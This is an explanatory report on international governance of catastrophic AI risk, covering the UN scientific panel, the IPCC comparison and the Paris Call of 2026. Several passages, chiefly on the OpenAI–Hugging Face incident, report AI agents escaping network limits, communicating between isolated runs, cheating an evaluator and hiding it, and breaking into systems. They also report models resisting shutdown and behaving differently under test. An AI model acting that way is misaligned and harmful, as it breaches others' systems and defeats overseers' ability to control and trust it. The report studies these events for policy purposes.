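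The agency's finding would still be useful, because it would be more credible than an accusation from a rival intelligence service. Other governments could respond with their own sanctions or stop selling the country chips, and they would have some months to prepare their defenses against whatever the model could do. Since 2022 the General Assembly has also met to debate every veto, so the accused government would have to defend itself in public. The possibility of exposure might deter some cheating. But a public finding could also persuade rivals to speed up their own training, which would defeat the purpose of the limit.

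### Going ahead without every power

Some governments are acting without waiting for unanimity. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a short statement, which appears on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and call states together when AI systems reached certain capability levels.

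The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was on that list. France's absence stands out because France convened the Council's meeting on AI two days later. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* made that absence its headline. The statement creates no obligations and gives the proposed institution no power to punish anyone. Its signatories can regulate AI within their own borders, but few of the leading AI companies are based there.

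The leaders had practical reasons for concern. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can investigate such a breach without American consent, but it would need American cooperation to inspect the system responsible.

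Some governments want more than the September statement, and others worry about who would run any resulting system. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". Critics of the nuclear system similarly object that it divides countries into those that may have the bomb and those that may not.

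Hallas (2026) noted in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the September statement resembles Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global body. In July, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that they broadly agreed on a body that would set standards, certify that companies met them, and restrict access to systems that were too dangerous. All three wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

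American leadership would give such a body authority that the UN lacks over most of the leading companies. It would also bring back the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, since China has little reason to accept rules written by its main competitor. Washington has not agreed to lead, either. Anthropic cannot supply the missing authority, and it describes governments as the only actors that can negotiate international agreements. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Anthropic has given outside evaluators permanent access, but this is voluntary and does not constrain its competitors.

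The Paris Call of 9 November brought governments and companies into the same agreement. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives an earlier list of six governments and ten companies and says the statement remains open to others. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

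The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, and both groups committed to sharing information about serious incidents. The text contains no deadlines or penalties, and leaves enforcement to national authorities. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The Dutch and French versions list verification among the areas where results are urgently needed, but the Canadian version omits it.

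These coalitions may have more influence over hardware than over the companies that train models. The Netherlands signed both statements and is home to ASML, the main supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands, Japan and other chip-making economies could together make access to equipment conditional on inspections, as Belfield proposes for chips. The US government would have a say because ASML's machines contain American technology, and participating countries would risk retaliation and lost sales. Neither the September statement nor the Paris Call mentions chips.

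## Is the UN too slow, and its agenda too broad, to deal with catastrophic risk?

The UN has been slow to reach agreement on AI but much quicker to assess it. Almost two years passed between member states' promise of a scientific panel and its first report, but the Panel then examined a serious AI incident within about two months. The complaint that the UN neglects catastrophic risk fits its intergovernmental talks better than the Panel's work. Governments at the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026 converged on other subjects, while the Panel devoted its first brief, that September, to loss of human control.

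### Why the climate panel takes so long

Guterres has cited the IPCC as a model since 2023, and its timetable is the main reason to think a similar body would be too slow for AI. Governments help choose the questions, scientists write chapters assessing published studies rather than doing new research, and governments and outside experts comment on drafts. Delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they all accept it.

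A full IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke's Council on Foreign Relations analysis, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which recommends the IPCC's process to AI researchers, counts six assessment reports in 37 years. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes.

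The slow approval has a purpose, since a government that has accepted every line of a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science later. But it also lets governments weaken the findings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants said the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates. They also said its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change, compared with the upper range of model projections. They expected an AI version of the IPCC to face similar pressure, because developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down their systems' risks.

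AI also changes much faster than the climate. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate held for a six-year cycle, task length would grow more than a thousandfold between assessments. It would grow three- to eightfold in a single year, so even an annual report would describe systems well behind the newest ones.

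Faster publication does not solve the separate problem of access to evidence. Climate scientists can measure temperatures without asking an oil company, but the Panel found that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share.

### How the Panel differs

The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Besides their yearly reports, they can publish shorter thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Their findings do not need approval from governments or the UN. The July report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. This means a single objector cannot hold up publication the way a government can at the IPCC.

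Governments disagreed about this independence. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. They largely prevailed, which made the Panel faster but left governments with less of a stake in its conclusions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise in which experts would report twice a year, and an advisory council could change the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds vote or add dissenting footnotes.

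The Panel may find it harder to keep its distance from companies than from governments. By Oweke's count, four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, according to the Panel's *FAQ*, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it. The resolution that created the Panel left its working methods largely undefined, so members had to write their own rules while preparing their first report. The thematic briefs let the Panel work quickly, but they get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

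### Was the UN slow?

Member states agreed to create the Panel in September 2024, settled its terms in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The members first met on 3 March and presented their report in Geneva on 6 July. The process took about 22 months, including four months of work by the experts, who met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Most of the delay came from negotiation and recruitment, which the UN will not have to repeat every year.

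A smaller group was faster than the UN. Britain commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI at the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim version six months later. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence from before December 2025. The UN's first report arrived more than two years after the British interim version, although the Panel answers to a much larger group of countries.

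The Panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is better evidence of what the Panel can do now that it exists. It examines the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on their network access and communicated between runs that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of both companies' systems, all without a human directing the individual steps.

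The July report could not have covered the breach, which became public only after the report's release. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates the breach to July, and the Panel published the brief about two months later, on 21 September. By then, an IPCC-style process would barely have begun to choose its authors.

Bengio, who now co-chairs the Panel, said in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal that conflicted with their intentions and both the ability and the opportunity to pursue it. He said researchers had long warned of this combination, and that it had now occurred in a real system. The Panel thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had failed. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of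 their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable. It described how fields such as aviation and nuclear power manage similar problems but made no recommendations. Some of the speed came from releasing the text as an advance, unedited version.

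The brief also relied on statements from OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. If the companies had kept quiet, the Panel would have had no power to find out what had happened. The Panel pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern.

Governments take longer to act on such findings. When Bengio briefed the Security Council two days after the brief appeared, he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua. He also called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Two months later, the summit in Barbados asked member states only to begin discussing a risk framework. The next Dialogue will take place on 3–4 May 2027 (UN, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*),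 more than seven months after the brief.

An annual meeting is poorly suited to a technology that changes this quickly. The Panel itself wanted more sustained talks between developers, governments and scientists, and called a UN platform "one promising option" for them. But the UN's procedures explain only part of the delay. The Paris Call was ready seven weeks after the brief, partly because its signatories went ahead without the United States and China. A text that both countries had to accept would take longer in any forum. The criticism that the UN is too slow still applies to agreement among its members, but no longer to its scientific work.

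### Who thinks the UN neglects catastrophic risk?

Few critics say outright that the UN gives catastrophic risk too little weight. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, comes close. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, but said that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions". He was criticizing the lack of action more than the choice of subjects.

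Other researchers have raised parts of the argument. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warned in 2023 that broad representation might make it harder for an AI panel to overcome scientific challenges and reach meaningful consensus. It recommended choosing experts who do cutting-edge work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, found that many researchers wanted Bengio's British-commissioned report to continue and keep its focus on advanced AI. They saw a need for a body with a narrower task, though they did not necessarily object to a UN panel.

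The full argument would be roughly as follows. A catastrophe could be irreversible, so governments should give it more attention than its probability alone would suggest. The UN, however, considers the concerns of all its members, most of which neither build frontier AI nor have the means to test it. When a two-day meeting has to cover jobs, languages, schools and human rights, little time remains for the few systems that might cause a disaster, even if every delegate takes the danger seriously.

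The Panel's remit lends this some support. The General Assembly limited both the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI. The Panel interprets this limit as excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military. It can therefore study whether AI would help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, but not whether AI would help an army do so. Even on the first question, the Panel said the extent of the risk remained poorly understood. The Security Council can discuss military AI but has no scientific panel of its own on the subject.

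The Panel's membership is deliberately mixed, with expertise that the Panel describes as ranging from core technical AI, through applied AI, safety and infrastructure, to policy, ethics and impact. Its members elected two chairs with different concerns. Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning about loss of control over AI, while Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, is known for defending press freedom and reliable information. Bengio's election makes it unlikely that the Panel wants to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk.

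### What got attention in July 2026

Frontier risks take up a modest share of the July report. The main passages on them fall on about seven of the 39 pages from the summary to the end of the text, and those seven pages also cover subjects such as AI literacy and the environment. By the same rough count, human rights, information, culture and children take up about ten pages. The Panel also listed possible subjects for later briefs, including child safety, the environment, space and financial markets. The list did not include loss of control, although the Panel said it could add other subjects.

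Page counts can be a poor measure of emphasis, though. The Panel put its warning in the summary, where even a government that read nothing else would see it. It wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It said that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that some AI models in laboratory tests had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also warned that models may recognize when they are being tested and behave differently, which would make the tests less useful.

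The critics have a stronger case against the Dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. According to the program in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first day had one hour on the Panel's report, then three hours of speeches under the title "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches". The afternoon sessions covered AI's opportunities and implications, and the divides between countries.

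Safety did have its own session on the second day, and the UN's recording of it, *Thematic discussion 3*, runs almost three hours. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead the discussion, later urged governments to act on it. According to the standfirst of her article, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), AI risks are "at our front door" and the means to address them are already available.

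Little of this reached the official conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging convergence identified by the meeting's chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. These were AI's promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, and the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, to protect human rights and especially children, and to cooperate internationally. None of the four mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control.

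The chairs were recording what delegates seemed to agree on, so the omission does not prove that nobody raised the subject. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies lack a consensus about AI's risks, the safeguards it requires and who should set them. A summary limited to points of agreement will tend to leave out a danger that delegates dispute, however serious it is. The IPCC's critics make much the same complaint about consensus.

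### The case for a broad agenda

Many developing countries would reject the idea that access and inequality are distractions. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, called cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South "key" and wanted financing with measurable progress. UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) quotes Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, as saying that AI could be "a great equalizer" for many countries. These countries have reason to worry about being left behind. The Panel reports that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China another 15 percent.

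Today's AI failures can also be deadly. The Panel describes translation software for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a message about intravenous insecticides. A health minister in either country could reasonably want the UN to deal with such errors before it deals with a danger that experts still argue about.

Widening access to AI and reducing catastrophic risk also overlap more than the dispute suggests. The Panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Someone seeking help with an attack might therefore succeed by switching languages, so work on neglected languages would help prevent misuse. The Panel also thinks the Global South is especially vulnerable to misuse because many countries there have fewer means of coping with it. Helping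 those countries test AI systems and respond to attacks would serve both agendas, although building data centers or training teachers would do much less for safety.

A broad agenda may also bring in governments that would ignore a meeting about frontier AI alone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recounts that Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis recommended that the Panel report on benefits as well as risks, to engage as many member states as possible. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had no part in major discussions of AI governance. Their support matters for catastrophic risk because AI agents and stolen models can cross their borders, and because a safety agreement would be weaker if developers could move to countries outside it. Attendance in Geneva suggests that the broad agenda drew governments in, but it is not yet clear that countries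 that come to discuss development will stay to negotiate about safety.

Defenders of the UN can also point out that a specialist assessment already exists, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. More than 100 independent experts worked on it, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and from organizations including the UN. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the Panel, which cites the report repeatedly and so has less need to repeat its work in full. This division of labor makes sense for research but less sense for diplomacy, because only the Panel has a mandate to present its findings to all member states at the Dialogue.

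### Does the charge still fit?

This criticism fitted the UN well in 2024 and 2025. None of the advisory body's 2024 recommendations was specifically about frontier AI, and the August 2025 resolution emphasized development. If a loss-of-control incident had occurred, the UN would have had no standing scientific body to assess it.

This criticism fits the Panel poorly now. The members chose loss of control for their first brief, even though they had not listed it among their plans, and released the brief when world leaders were in New York. Bengio then told the Security Council that catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control were the three major threats from frontier AI. Guterres put safeguards for the most advanced systems at the center of his autumn speeches. As of December 2026, the claim that UN leaders ignore catastrophic risk is out of date, and the Trump administration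 now accuses them of exaggerating it.

The Dialogue has had no chance to change since July. Its next session will run back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for the development goals, which could lead it to cover the same subjects as before. The new chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea, which hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2024, and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with about 50,000 people and no frontier AI developers.
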